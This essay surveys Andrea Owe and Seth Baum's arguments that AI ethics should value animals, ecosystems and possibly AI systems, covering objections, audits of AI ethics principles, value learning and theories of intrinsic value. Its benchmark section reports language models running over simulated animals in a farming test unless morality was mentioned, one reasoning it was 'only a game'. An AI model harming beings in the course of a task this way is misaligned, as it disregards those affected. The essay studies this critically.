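# Andrea Owe on the moral consideration of nonhumans in AI ethics

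## Who Andrea Owe is, and her argument against valuing only humans

Andrea Owe is an environmental philosopher who argues that it is a mistake to value only humans in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She thinks animals, ecosystems and perhaps AI systems should count for their own sake, and that people who build AI should design and use it accordingly. She developed this position at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies disasters large enough to threaten civilisation, and wrote most of the relevant papers with Seth Baum, GCRI's executive director.

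Owe has a background in environmental and development studies, environmental philosophy and fine art, according to *Andrea Owe*, her profile at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). She was a visiting researcher at CSER in April and May 2022. Earlier she worked at the University of Oslo, in the Arne Næss Programme on Global Justice and the Environment. While there, she wrote *Environmental ethics in outer space* (2018), which asks how humans should live beyond Earth, not only how they could. Her later chapter *Greening the Universe* (2022) makes an environmental case for expanding into space. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with limited resources, Owe says she was a research intern at GCRI around 2018 and later a research associate there. She also says she helped draft an AI governance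 standard for the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, so that it would cover nonhuman welfare. Baum and Owe's *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe* (2023) still lists GCRI as her affiliation.

### Value and anthropocentrism

Owe's work relies on the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value. A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps to bring about something else of value. In an example from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, someone might want to save a species because its extinction would be bad in itself, or because people use it for food or medicine. "Nonhumans" covers everything that is not human, including animals, plants, species, ecosystems, lifeless landscapes and artifacts such as AI systems.

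*Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Owe and Baum, 2021) uses "moral consideration" to mean actively valuing a nonhuman for its own sake. Owe (2021) explains in a summary of the paper, under the same title, that neglect counts as a failure to do this, just as outright denial does. An engineer who moves a data centre for the sake of the fish in a river gives them moral consideration, but one who moves it to avoid a fine, or who never thinks about the river, does not. The definition is demanding, since a code of AI ethics that leaves animals out fails to meet it even if everyone who drafted the code cares about animals.

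Owe and Baum take two senses of "anthropocentrism" from environmental ethics, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's account of the paper. Ontological anthropocentrism is the view that humans are separate in kind from the rest of nature. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, Baum and Owe (2023) give the everyday example of using the word "nature" only for things that humans have not affected, as if humans were not part of it. Ethical anthropocentrism is the view that only humans have intrinsic value. Someone who objects to cramped hen houses only because they breed diseases that people catch holds this view.

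A person can hold either view without the other. A biologist may regard humans as just another primate and still think that nothing else matters for its own sake, while a believer in the immortal human soul may think that torturing a dog is wrong in itself. Owe argues against the ethical view. The ontological view is relevant because people often base the ethical view on it.

### The argument of 2021

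In Owe's summary the case runs roughly as follows.

1. Humans are animals and part of nature.
2. Things that people commonly value for their own sake in humans, such as life and welfare, exist in many nonhumans too.
3. To value something for its own sake in humans, and not to value the same thing in nonhumans, is an unfair bias.
4. Some things that are not human traits at all, such as biodiversity, may also have value for their own sake.
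5. Anyone who insists that only humans count must reject all of these arguments, which is untenable. So nonhumans merit moral consideration.

Owe and Baum's conclusion is modest, which makes it easier to establish. Ethical anthropocentrism is a claim about all nonhumans, so a single counterexample refutes it. If the suffering of one pig is bad in itself, the view is false, whatever is true of forests or software. Its defenders therefore have to rebut every argument Owe and Baum list. If only one argument succeeds, though, it establishes the conclusion only for the nonhumans it covers.

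Nobody in this debate disputes that humans are animals, but that fact alone doesn't show what has value, because a premise about what exists cannot by itself yield a conclusion about what matters. A valuable part also doesn't make the whole valuable, just as a diamond in a gravel pit doesn't make the gravel valuable. The premise does remove one defence of valuing only humans. If humans stood outside nature, that might explain why pain mattered only in them, but "humans are not supernatural", as Baum and Owe put it. Common descent also gives a reason to expect that other animals' nervous systems produce something like human pain, which makes the argument's next step more likely to be true.

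So the argument depends mostly on the traits humans share with nonhumans, and pain is the strongest example. People asked why a child's pain is bad will talk about how it feels to the child, and are unlikely to mention the child's species. But if pain is bad because of how it feels, it is bad in any being that feels it that way, and someone who counts it in children but gives it no weight in pigs needs to explain why. Baum and Owe also include the capacity to form preferences and having a life worth living among the morally relevant traits that are not unique to humans.

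People may value humans for their rationality, the capacity to act on reasons, but this does little to support anthropocentrism. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) points out that infants and people with severe mental disabilities do not act on reasons, so a rationality criterion would exclude them as well as pigs. Counting *potential* rationality might include them again, but it is unclear what it takes to be potentially rational. A rational visitor from another planet would also meet the criterion, so anyone who adopts it has given up the view that only humans have intrinsic value.

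Owe mentions life alongside welfare, but life is a weaker example. People who value human life for its own sake may value a life with thoughts and attachments, rather than the metabolism that humans share with plants. If so, plants lack what these people value, and there is no bias in treating them differently. Biocentrists, who hold that every living thing has intrinsic value, would disagree, but they need an argument other than the charge of inconsistency.

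The argument is harder to make for species and ecosystems. A wolf can suffer, but its species and the forest it lives in cannot. Some philosophers ascribe interests to species by analogy with individuals, but a sceptic will question that analogy. Without it, the argument depends on the claim that some things have value despite not being human traits, which has weaker support. Owe's summary calls the arguments for valuing such things "compelling" and gives biodiversity as the example. A year later, in *Nonhuman Value*, a survey of the field, Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022) reported that philosophical analyses had found the arguments for biodiversity's intrinsic value weak. They also describe other defences of natural diversity in a broader sense, so the question remains open. Still, an opponent could accept the whole case for animals without extending it to species and ecosystems.

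The shared-trait step of the argument would apply to an AI system that felt pain, whatever it was made of, but the argument gives no way to tell whether any AI system does. Baum and Owe think more advanced future forms of AI, such as software emulations of a brain, are especially likely to have intrinsic value.

### Objections

The best-known defence of favouring one's own species is Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. Williams denied that there is any cosmic standpoint from which to measure how much humans matter. He argued that humans matter to humans, and that "she is a human being" can be a perfectly good reason for helping someone, without appeal to a further trait such as rationality. He thought the comparison with racism failed because racists usually feel they must invent a further reason, such as that the people they despise are stupid,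 whereas people openly give being human as a reason in itself. He also imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humanity. If a human weighed the case impartially and agreed with them, Williams thought it would be fair to ask which side that person was on.

If Williams is right about loyalty, people may give human pain extra weight, and treating equal pain equally is not the only fair policy. But loyalty comes in degrees, and ethical anthropocentrism is the claim that nonhumans have no intrinsic value. Parents put their own children first without thinking the neighbours' children are worthless. The bias Owe describes is the extreme case of valuing something in humans but not in nonhumans, and ordinary partiality doesn't require it. Owe and Baum don't claim that a pig's pain and a person's must count equally, which is the view that Williams's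 argument would seriously weaken.

His point about the missing cosmic standpoint is harder to dismiss, since calling something valuable "for its own sake" can sound like calling it valuable from no one's point of view. A distinction in Onora O'Neill's *Environmental Values, Anthropocentrism and Speciesism* (1997) helps. O'Neill holds that all ethical reasoning is anthropocentric in one sense, because it addresses agents, but that how strongly it prefers the human species is a separate question. She thinks that reasoning from obligations can provide quite strong, if incomplete, reasons to protect the natural world, including individual animals. Fiorella Battaglia reaches a similar conclusion in AI ethics. In *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions*, Battaglia (2026) faults anthropocentrism for its history of assuming human superiority and for its narrow moral circle. But she also thinks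 ethics would lose its foundation if it gave up the appeal to "the human", particularly where that appeal makes humans responsible for the well-being of others. Owe can accept most of this, because even if only humans have duties, they may have duties to nonhumans.

Bryan Norton, an American environmental philosopher, would ask what practical difference the theory makes rather than dispute it. His "convergence hypothesis" is that people who value nature only for humanity's sake will support the same policies as people who value nature for itself, provided they take a long view and count everything humans get from nature, including beauty and the chance to revise their own tastes. If he is right, intrinsic value adds nothing as a guide to policy. This objection is more awkward for Owe and Baum than Williams's is, because they want AI developers to behave differently.

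Norton's claim is empirical, and the evidence looks mixed. People have reason to save species that provide food or medicine. But a beetle that lives in a single valley, and that nobody eats or studies, could go extinct with almost no harm to people. Norton's defenders can answer that nobody knows in advance which species an ecosystem depends on, so it is prudent to keep them all. That is a decent reason to keep most species, but a weak reason to forgo a profitable mine when a nearly identical beetle lives in the next valley. Human and animal interests conflict more clearly in farming, which lies outside Norton's concern with environmental policy, because the cramped cages that harm hens also make eggs cheap. Kant's argument for protecting animals has a similar weakness. According to Battaglia, Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it threatens to degrade the character of the person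 who commits it, which gives him little reason to object to cruelty that has no such effect.

Convergence also relies on people depending on the rest of nature, and technology could weaken that dependence. Owe considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broad abilities that might come to dominate human society or much more. She writes that even a very well-designed AGI could be catastrophic for some nonhumans if its purpose were to advance human interests. A defender of Norton's view would have to show that humans with such an AGI would still need nonhumans such as beetles.

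A critic can also accept the entire argument and change nothing in practice. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026), an article in favour of including animals in such guidelines, calls this attitude "relative dismissal", a term from the philosopher Mary Midgley. Unlike absolute dismissers, who think animals don't count morally at all, relative dismissers grant them some intrinsic value but hold that duties to humans nearly always take priority, so that in practice one may mostly ignore animals. Owe's definition rules out simply ignoring animals, because that is a way of failing to consider them. But it still allows someone to consider animals' interests every time, give them a tiny weight, and conclude every time that human interests outweigh them. To answer that person, Owe and Baum would need a view about how much nonhumans count.

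Owe and Baum take no position on which nonhumans to consider or how to balance them against humans. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute explains that they set the question of relative weight aside to press for a more basic improvement. They don't commit to a moral framework either, so the argument is open to people who judge acts by consequences, duties or virtues. This makes sense as a way to gather allies. An animal-welfare campaigner and a defender of forests can both support the argument, though they would disagree about shooting deer to save saplings.

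In practice, it is also hard to postpone the question of how much moral weight nonhumans should have. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI, finds that the books' principles appear radical at face value and that all three books play this down. The number of insects shows why the principles appear radical. By a common rough estimate, ten quintillion insects are alive at any moment, more than a billion for each person. If each insect had a billionth of a human's moral weight, and if such weights simply add up, insects would count for more than humanity does. The 2021 argument rules out giving every nonhuman a weight of zero, but it does not settle whether an insect's weight should be a billionth, more, or zero.

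## How far AI ethics attends to nonhumans, and what Owe and Baum would change

Whatever weight an insect deserves, most work in AI ethics doesn't get as far as asking. Owe and Baum checked this in 2021 by going through sets of ethical principles, research projects and book chapters, and recording how many paid any attention to nonhumans. Owe gives these results in a summary of the paper:

| What they examined | Total | No attention to nonhumans |
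|---|---|---|
| Sets of AI ethics principles | 84 | 76 (90%) |
| Projects to build AGI | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 44 | 38 (86%) |
| Chapters of the anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 17 | 13 (76%) |

Owe and Baum took some of this material from earlier surveys. Anna Jobin and colleagues had gathered the 84 sets of principles for one survey. The 45 projects came from GCRI's surveys of AGI research in 2017 and 2020, from which Owe and Baum used mainly the projects' goals. In the two books, AI systems were the only nonhumans to get dedicated attention, in discussions of whether a machine could have moral status. No chapter gave animals or ecosystems the same treatment.

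Baum and Owe later cited the same study as finding that 8 of 34 chapters mention nonhumans, but the 2021 numbers add up to 10 of 61. They don't explain the difference. By either count, fewer than a quarter of the chapters mention nonhumans, so their argument doesn't depend on which is right.

The count is good evidence that most of the documents leave nonhumans out, because a single mention of ecosystems would have counted as attention. The eight sets of principles that met this standard may not all give nonhumans moral consideration in Owe's sense, since a code can mention rivers only because people drink from them. But the percentages are a rough measure of neglect, because they treat a code for hospital software, which has little reason to mention pigs, like a code meant for all of AI. The omission also reveals little about what a document's drafters think. Baum and Owe believe it is mainly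 an oversight, and report that people in AI ethics have generally welcomed their contributions. If they are right, the omission should be fairly easy to correct.

### The recommendations

Owe and Baum make five recommendations. The first is research, including work on how to balance humans against nonhumans, which their own paper sets aside. They also want studies of algorithmic bias against nonhumans. AI systems tend to reproduce biases in their training data, and research in ecolinguistics, the study of how people talk about the natural world, finds that English favours humans. Researchers had long examined racial and other social biases in AI, but Baum and Owe wrote that bias against nonhumans had received no attention.

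Owe and Baum also recommend that statements of AI ethics principles recognise the intrinsic value of nonhumans. Owe's example of good practice is the Montréal Declaration, which came out of citizen deliberations in 2017 and requires AI to allow the well-being of all sentient beings to grow. Owe and Baum suggest a stronger version, in which the main purpose of AI would have to be improving the lives of all sentient creatures and the state of the natural environment, now and in the future. This version adds ecosystems and turns a limit on AI into a goal. Few AI systems could meet it as written. A program that does a bakery's accounts, for example, would fail even if it harmed no animals, because its main purpose is accurate accounting.

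*AI Ethics Guidelines* quotes the Montréal Declaration's explanation that AI must let people pursue their preferences as long as they don't harm other sentient beings. This wording is demanding enough if people take it literally, since it would seem to rule out an app that finds the nearest steakhouse.

Baum and Owe would also rename some initiatives. They think "AI for people" is a good name, but "AI for the world" or "AI for the universe" would be better. They acknowledge that human-centred slogans helped to shift attention from the private interests of developers to the public interest. The broader names might lose some of that emphasis.

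Owe and Baum's third recommendation is that developers consider projects that benefit nonhumans when choosing what to build. Their model was AI for Earth, a Microsoft programme that supported conservation projects such as Wild Me, which uses image analysis to monitor endangered species. Microsoft has since folded this work into its broader AI for Good Lab. Baum and Owe also mention a mosquito control project that aimed to reduce dengue fever with as little environmental disruption as possible. A project like that may be good for an ecosystem even if everyone involved cares only about people, so it doesn't show that anyone has given nonhumans moral consideration.

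Baum and Owe also argue that developers should consider the harm their systems accidentally do to nonhumans, and that a system is better left unused if the harm is bad enough. Their main example is energy use. They cite a 2019 estimate that training a single model could emit as much greenhouse gas as one or several cars do over their lifetimes. They suggest using tools such as the social cost of carbon, which puts a price on the damage done by a tonne of emissions, to decide whether a system is worth its energy. But economists calculate that price mostly from harm to people, so a developer who relied on it alone would largely overlook harm to nonhumans.

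AI can harm animals intentionally as well as accidentally. Coghlan and Parker have drawn up a framework of the ways AI can damage animals' interests, and *AI Ethics Guidelines*, which draws on it, gives the example of automated systems that find and kill "pest" species. Owe and Baum's recommendation about side effects fits a self-driving car that hits a badger better than it fits these systems, which are designed to kill animals.

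### Teaching a machine what nonhumans need

Owe and Baum's remaining recommendation is that researchers find ways to build the interests of nonhumans into AI systems. This is the hardest to carry out because a leading proposal for giving AI systems values relies on observing people.

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues against giving a powerful machine a fixed goal, because people are bad at writing down everything they care about. He proposes a machine that starts uncertain about what people want and learns it from what they do. If someone takes the stairs instead of the lift every morning, the machine might infer that they like exercise or fear lifts, and further observations would help it tell which.

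Suppose such a machine runs a hen house. It observes the farmer packing the hens in tightly and shoppers buying the cheapest eggs, so it infers that people care a lot about cheap eggs and not much about hens. That may describe those people accurately, but the machine can't learn what the hens need from these observations.

An AI system could watch the hens instead. Animal welfare scientists do something similar when they test how hard a hen will push against a weighted door to reach a nest. Baum and Owe write that learning from human behaviour may not readily carry over to nonhumans, but this is less of a problem for hens than for some other nonhumans. Even so, a hen can't express a preference about a kind of housing it has never seen, and what it chooses today may be bad for it later. A forest makes no choices to observe, and although people can measure the age of its trees or the number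 of its species, they have to decide which measurements show that it is doing well. Baum and Owe add that behaviour is an imperfect guide to human values too, and that nobody can observe people who don't exist yet.

Owe and Baum suggest proxies, people who speak for those who can't speak for themselves. Giersberg (2026), in *Seen but overlooked*, lists candidates to speak for animals, including welfare scientists, behavioural biologists, vets, animal ethicists and specialist organisations, and would like them to work together. Giersberg accepts that no human representative can do an animal full justice.

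The choice of proxies may decide the outcome. A vet who works for an egg company and a campaigner who wants to abolish egg farming may both know a great deal about hens but disagree about whether they should be farmed at all. *AI Ethics Guidelines* recommends representatives without vested interests, and notes that animal advocates and welfare experts already sit on some official committees that set welfare standards. That recommendation would exclude the vet, but it would not resolve a disagreement between two impartial ecologists if one wanted more deer in the forest and the other wanted more saplings.

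Russell thinks his approach already accounts for animals to a large extent. Many people care about animals, so a machine that serves human preferences will give animals as much weight as people do. It should also be less short-sighted than people, which may help animals further. This approach has the advantages that the machine will give animals more weight if people come to care more about them, and that no engineer can impose a personal view of how much animals matter on everyone else. It may also be safer, because a very powerful machine that gave nonhumans weight independent of human preferences might weigh the interests of the world's insects against those of humanity and decide against humanity.

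But under Russell's answer, the machine would protect animals only as much as people care about them, however much the animals suffer. A cave beetle might get no protection. If Owe is right that people are biased against nonhumans, the machine would copy the bias. It is also unclear which preferences the machine should learn. Many people who disapprove of cages buy eggs from caged hens. If the machine learns from purchases, hens will do badly. They may do much better if it follows what people would want after careful thought, but it can't learn that from behaviour alone.

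### Tests of bias against animals

When Owe and Baum proposed a study of bias against nonhumans, they had reasons to suspect it but no measurements. In 2022 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues, including the philosopher Peter Singer, described "speciesist" patterns, meaning discrimination by species, in image recognition, language models and recommender systems. AnimalHarmBench followed in 2025. It puts questions about animals to a language model, and a second model scores the answers for the harm they might do. (A different test also began as the Animal Harm Benchmark. Its makers renamed it ANIMA in May 2026, according to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026).)

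In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements they regarded as speciesist. Many expressed speciesism offhandedly, as in praise for a pair of buffalo-hide boots. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. They condemned fur most often and meat least. It is hard to call the 34% a failure unless one agrees that practices such as wearing buffalo hide are wrong, and many people don't. The models' answers do show that they largely share ordinary Western opinion.

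The researchers compared models with people and found mixed results. On a questionnaire about attitudes to animals, most models scored as less speciesist than the average American participant. But in a dilemma about two sinking boats, the models nearly always chose to save one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs, and they favoured humans more strongly than adult or child participants did. In another dilemma, a human and a chimpanzee needed the same medicine. When the two were described as having equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference, whereas people chose the human.

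Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models weigh mental ability rather than species. If so, this isn't the bias Owe describes, because the models apply one standard to everyone, although infants would rank low under it. The evidence is weak, since the chimpanzee dilemma drew attention to mental ability and the questionnaires were probably in the models' training data.

The researchers also asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models complied 59% of the time on average for pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. Mental ability is a poor explanation for this difference, since pigs aren't obviously less intelligent than dogs. The models seem to have learned a custom instead.

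Models that act on someone's behalf can do more damage than models that only give opinions. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. A customer might ask for a traditional spectacle in Seville, and the options would include a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would avoid the harmful options 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided them 19% of the time.

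The comparison with chance makes the models look worse than they may be, because the researchers designed the harmful option to fit the customer's request best. A human travel agent might well book the bullfight too, but the study didn't test any. The differences between outings are more informative. The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but an Orlando marine park only 1% of the time. They tended to do better on activities where animal welfare made up a larger share of public discussion. With only 13 scenarios, this is weak evidence, but it fits Baum and Owe's suspicion that models absorb such biases from what people write.

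In *HarvestBench*, by Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), nine models drove tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel out of about 200. Every tractor had enough fuel to spare all the animals. In one version the instructions said that the crew's score would depend partly on its morality, without mentioning animals, while the other version left morality out.

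Of the six models that reasoned before answering and gave results that could be compared across both versions, five drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met when the instructions mentioned morality. Without that mention, all six drove over at least 84%. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% with the mention and 100% without it. The models hardly ever hit rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. However, at least one model reasoned that killing an animal was acceptable because it was only a game.

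This bears on whether statements of principle are worth writing. *AI Ethics Guidelines* cites a study in which reading ethical guidance made no immediate difference to how engineers and students answered ethical questions about technology. By contrast, a brief mention of morality changed most of these models' conduct almost completely. But four bullet points about how to drive the tractor, none of which mentioned animals, were enough to weaken the effect. They raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%.

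Training might affect a model more deeply than instructions do. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small language model on about 3,000 artificial documents that associated being a helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on ANIMA, their test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. The comparison is uneven, since the first version was trained on about 27 times as much relevant text. Its advantage also disappeared after ordinary training on 5,000 examples of unrelated tasks, and AI companies use far more than that. Unlike Russell's method, this one doesn't need people to behave as if animals mattered, but somebody still has to write the documents, and that person acts as a kind of proxy for the animals.

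### Whether the neglect persists

According to *AI Ethics Guidelines*, only a tiny number of the hundreds of published guidelines considered how AI might affect animals as of January 2026. Microsoft's, Google's and the G20's guidelines leave animals out. Australia's refer to the environment and the OECD's to the planet, terms that could include animals but don't have to. UNESCO mentions animal welfare in a preamble. These are only examples, so they can't show whether the 90% figure from 2021 has fallen. *Anthropocentrism and Environmental Wellbeing in AI Ethics Standards*, a 2023 review by Rigley and colleagues, covered a larger set of 146 standards, and *AI Ethics Guidelines* cites their work as evidence that most such documents omit animals.

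The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't mention animals, but the voluntary code of practice published in 2025 to help companies comply with it includes risks to "non-human welfare" as an example of the systemic risks they should look for. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, and the welfare of nonhuman beings is one of the many things it wants Claude to weigh. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the travel test, though no better than chance, and the test can't show whether the constitution affected the result.

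Animals are missing even from discussions of AI used on animals. Giersberg reports that when people in animal farming raise ethical questions about digital tools, such as privacy and trust, they mean the privacy and trust of the people using them. Animal scientists often assume that a camera or microphone in a barn can only benefit the animals.

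## What could make a nonhuman valuable for its own sake

A farmer who accepts that a barn camera should serve the animals as well as the people still has to decide which other nonhumans count for their own sake, and why. Hens can suffer, the stream behind the barn can't, and nobody knows whether the software that watches the hens ever could. In 2022 Owe, Baum and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, surveyed the answers that different moral theories give, without saying which theory is right. According to GCRI, the survey came out of Owe and Baum's earlier work on AI ethics, in which they argued for valuing nonhumans but couldn't go into the different ways of doing so. Owe and colleagues believe it was the first survey to cover both natural things and artifacts.

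They distinguish natural nonhumans, such as animals and forests, from artificial ones, such as machines and paintings. They also distinguish subject-based theories from object-based ones. Under a subject-based theory, what is right depends on the moral views of some population, as in a vote. Under an object-based theory, certain things are valuable whether or not any population values them. Suppose a town votes to hold a bullfight. The fight would be right under a subject-based theory that counts only the townspeople's votes. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who thought animals' suffering mattered as well as people's, would have said that the voters were mistaken.

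Owe and colleagues admit that both divisions are blurry. Bentham had moral views, so a subject-based theory could count him as a voter, and any voter may believe that suffering is bad regardless of what the other voters think. The natural and the artificial also overlap, since farmers have bred chickens for thousands of years and human activity has produced at least six crop species and a species of mosquito. The divisions are a convenient way to organise the material, and little in the survey depends on exactly where they fall.

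### Subject-based theories

A subject-based theory has to settle whose views count, how to find out what they are, and what to do when they conflict. It has two layers of value. The first is the satisfaction of the subjects' moral views, whatever they are, and the second is whatever the subjects value for its own sake. In an example from Owe and colleagues, one person values ecosystems and another values handkerchiefs. If the theory counts both people's views, ecosystems and handkerchiefs both gain some moral status, even if nobody can give a sensible argument for valuing handkerchiefs.

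Such a theory can include nonhumans if people value them. Owe and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Johansson-Stenman, in which 4% of Swedish adults gave animal welfare no intrinsic value, 43.5% valued it less than human welfare, 49.3% valued the two equally, and 3.2% valued animal welfare more. Few people, at least in Sweden, seem to think only humans count, which fits Baum and Owe's belief that AI ethics leaves animals out mainly by oversight.

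How to apply the theory to the other figures is less clear. If Swedes voted as they answered, the 52.5% who put animals level with humans or higher would win, and the country would have to take animal welfare as seriously as human welfare. But most Swedes eat meat, so using their purchases instead would change the result, as it would for Stuart Russell's proposed machine. Wording may matter too, since a person may care less about a pig when thinking of it as "pork" than as "Wilbur". Whichever measure is used, the theory protects these nonhumans only as far as people care about them.

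Nonhumans might instead count as subjects. Some animals behave in ways that researchers describe as fair or empathetic. It's easy enough to infer that a chicken dislikes a cramped cage, but much harder to learn its views on abstract moral questions, if it has any. The chicken therefore counts if a subject needs only preferences, perhaps with a human proxy to speak for it, but not if a subject must be capable of moral reasoning, a requirement that would also exclude human infants.

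AI systems are in nearly the opposite position. In 2022 Owe and colleagues wrote that AI systems struggled with moral reasoning, but today's models can argue about moral questions at length, which chickens cannot do. Whether the models hold moral views of their own is a separate question. Some legal scholars have considered giving sufficiently advanced systems legal personhood, and even the right to vote. Owe and colleagues point out that the ease of copying software poses a difficulty for this.

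Imagine a town of 1,000 voters deciding whether to drain a marsh to make room for a data centre. The people vote 700 to 300 against. The town also lets AI systems vote, and the company that wants the data centre runs one that favours draining the marsh. Its vote makes the count 700 to 301, so the marsh survives. But if the company increases the number of copies from one to 1,000 overnight, and they all vote the same way, the town votes 1,300 to 700 to drain the marsh.

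The town could count all the copies as one voter, but the company might then make each copy slightly different. Copies that had run separately for a year might also differ as much as identical twins, who each get a vote. A cap of 100 AI votes would also save the marsh, but if the copies are moral subjects, each would have only a tenth of a vote, which looks like the kind of bias Owe objects to. The best reason to exclude the copies is that the company chose what its system would value, so it has in effect given itself 1,000 votes. Owe and colleagues think the problem needs more work and don't offer a solution.

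Giving votes to animals' proxies would create a similar problem. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a citizens' panel that gives each species seats according to its population, its chance of being sentient and how sentient it would be. If insects have a 10% chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience, they would get about a hundred representatives for each human representative.

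### Object-based theories

Object-based theories avoid counting votes, but they have to say which things are valuable. Owe and colleagues group them under seven headings.

Biocentrists, who value all life, usually appeal to conation, an organism's inborn tendency to keep itself going and to grow. They argue that a dandelion turning towards the light has a good of its own, which a gardener can set back. The philosopher Paul Taylor thought all living things had equal value. Critics reply that nobody could live by this view, since even vegans kill plants for food, and that it ignores whether a plant is one of millions or the last of its kind. A biocentrist can rank some lives above others, but must then explain the ranking by something other than life. A digital organism might be valuable for its own sake if conation is what matters, but not if value depends on wildness.

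Theories of wellbeing come in two main forms. In hedonistic theories, wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. These theories are hard to apply because it is hard to find out which things can feel. Scientists agree to some extent about vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, but much less about plants or single cells. In objective-list theories, wellbeing consists of the ingredients of a good life, such as friendship, play and knowledge. Some versions include functioning, the development of one's abilities, which doesn't require feelings. But a bread knife also functions, so these versions need a reason to exclude tools.

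Some philosophers value species as well as their members. Holmes Rolston observes that organisms are driven to sacrifice themselves to reproduce their kind, as a salmon does when it dies after spawning. He concludes that the species has something like interests of its own. But natural selection can explain the salmon's behaviour without assuming that the species has interests. Rolston also argues that each species has a unique, irreplaceable history. This argument doesn't depend on species having interests, and it gives a reason to value an old species above one recently created in a laboratory.

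Ecocentrism is the view that ecosystems have intrinsic value. Its defenders, including Aldo Leopold and Arne Næss, start from the fact that no organism can live without an ecosystem, and they think the connections between an ecosystem's parts make the whole worth more than the sum of those parts. The argument has to rest on these connections, because dependence alone doesn't make something valuable for its own sake. People can't live without oxygen either, but that only makes oxygen useful.

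Diversity increases when a group has more kinds of members, when the kinds differ more, and perhaps when their numbers are more even. A snail and a bat are more diverse than two snails. One defence of valuing diversity for its own sake is that a world is richer and better when more of nature's potential is realised. But some kinds of variety are bad. Owe and colleagues suggest that two happy ants may be better than a happy ant and a miserable one. A defender can reply that only diversity of kinds matters, not differences in how well individuals fare, but then a new kind of parasite would count as an improvement.

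Beauty is one of the few grounds for valuing something for its own sake that apply easily to lifeless things, such as a canyon on Mars. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that no one would ever see, one beautiful and one ugly, and thought the beautiful one better. Many people would say that neither world is better without an observer. If they are right, the canyon's beauty is valuable only for the pleasure it gives. GCRI was surprised that so little earlier work on intrinsic value had dealt with beauty or diversity.

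Finally, some philosophers think that more or less everything has intrinsic value. Owe and colleagues named this view omnism, leaving out the usual "-centrism" because the view has no centre. Scott Davison includes even the number 7, partly because he sees no clear line between what has value and what lacks it. Luciano Floridi suggests that anything containing information may have value, and that everything contains information. However, a theory on which everything has value may be no help in choosing between things.

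### A chicken, a forest and an AI system

The theories give different verdicts on the same three things.

| What has value | A farmed chicken | A forest | An AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Its organisms do | Only if it is alive in the relevant sense |
| Wellbeing (hedonistic) | Yes | Its animals do, if they can feel | Only if it can feel |
| Species | Only as a member of one | Its species do | Perhaps as a member of an artificial one |
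| Ecosystems | Only as part of one | Yes | Perhaps as part of a digital one |
| Diversity | It adds almost none | It usually adds a lot | A copy adds none, a new kind might |
| Beauty | Perhaps | Often | Perhaps |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a company wants to cut down the forest and build a farm where 100,000 hens would live well. A hedonist would compare the hens' enjoyment with that of the wild animals that would lose their homes, and might approve. Anyone who values ecosystems, species or diversity would probably object, because there are already more than 20 billion chickens and the hens would add hardly anything to what they value.

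If the company wants to build a data centre instead, the hedonist needs to know whether the AI systems inside would feel anything. If they would, and their experiences were mostly pleasant, there could be enough of them to outweigh the forest's animals and perhaps the townspeople too. If they wouldn't, the hedonist would give them no weight. An omnist wouldn't need to know whether the systems feel anything, but would still need a way to compare a server with a tree. So two AI developers who agree that nonhumans have intrinsic value could still build systems that treat the forest in opposite ways.

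### Objections to ecocentrism and omnism

Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, called ecocentrism "environmental fascism" because it seems to sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole. In the Galápagos, for example, conservationists shot more than 100,000 goats to protect native plants and giant tortoises. On Regan's view, protecting an island's health doesn't justify violating a goat's rights.

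Patrick Curry replies that ecocentrism need not be authoritarian, and Arne Johan Vetlesen replies that nobody has to choose between valuing individuals and valuing wholes. Vetlesen is right that someone can value both, and could then insist on moving the goats or using contraception where that would work. Where it wouldn't, protecting the goats still conflicts with protecting the island, and valuing both doesn't settle which to protect.

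In *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy*, Newman illustrates this complaint with a hypothetical rainforest. To protect the forest for its own sake, the government bans further clearing and restricts hunting, although an Indigenous community depends on both. If both the forest and the community have intrinsic value, that alone doesn't show which should take priority. The case also counts against a common defence of ecocentrism, that it must be good for people because people belong to ecosystems, since this community belongs to the forest and is worse off because the forest is protected.

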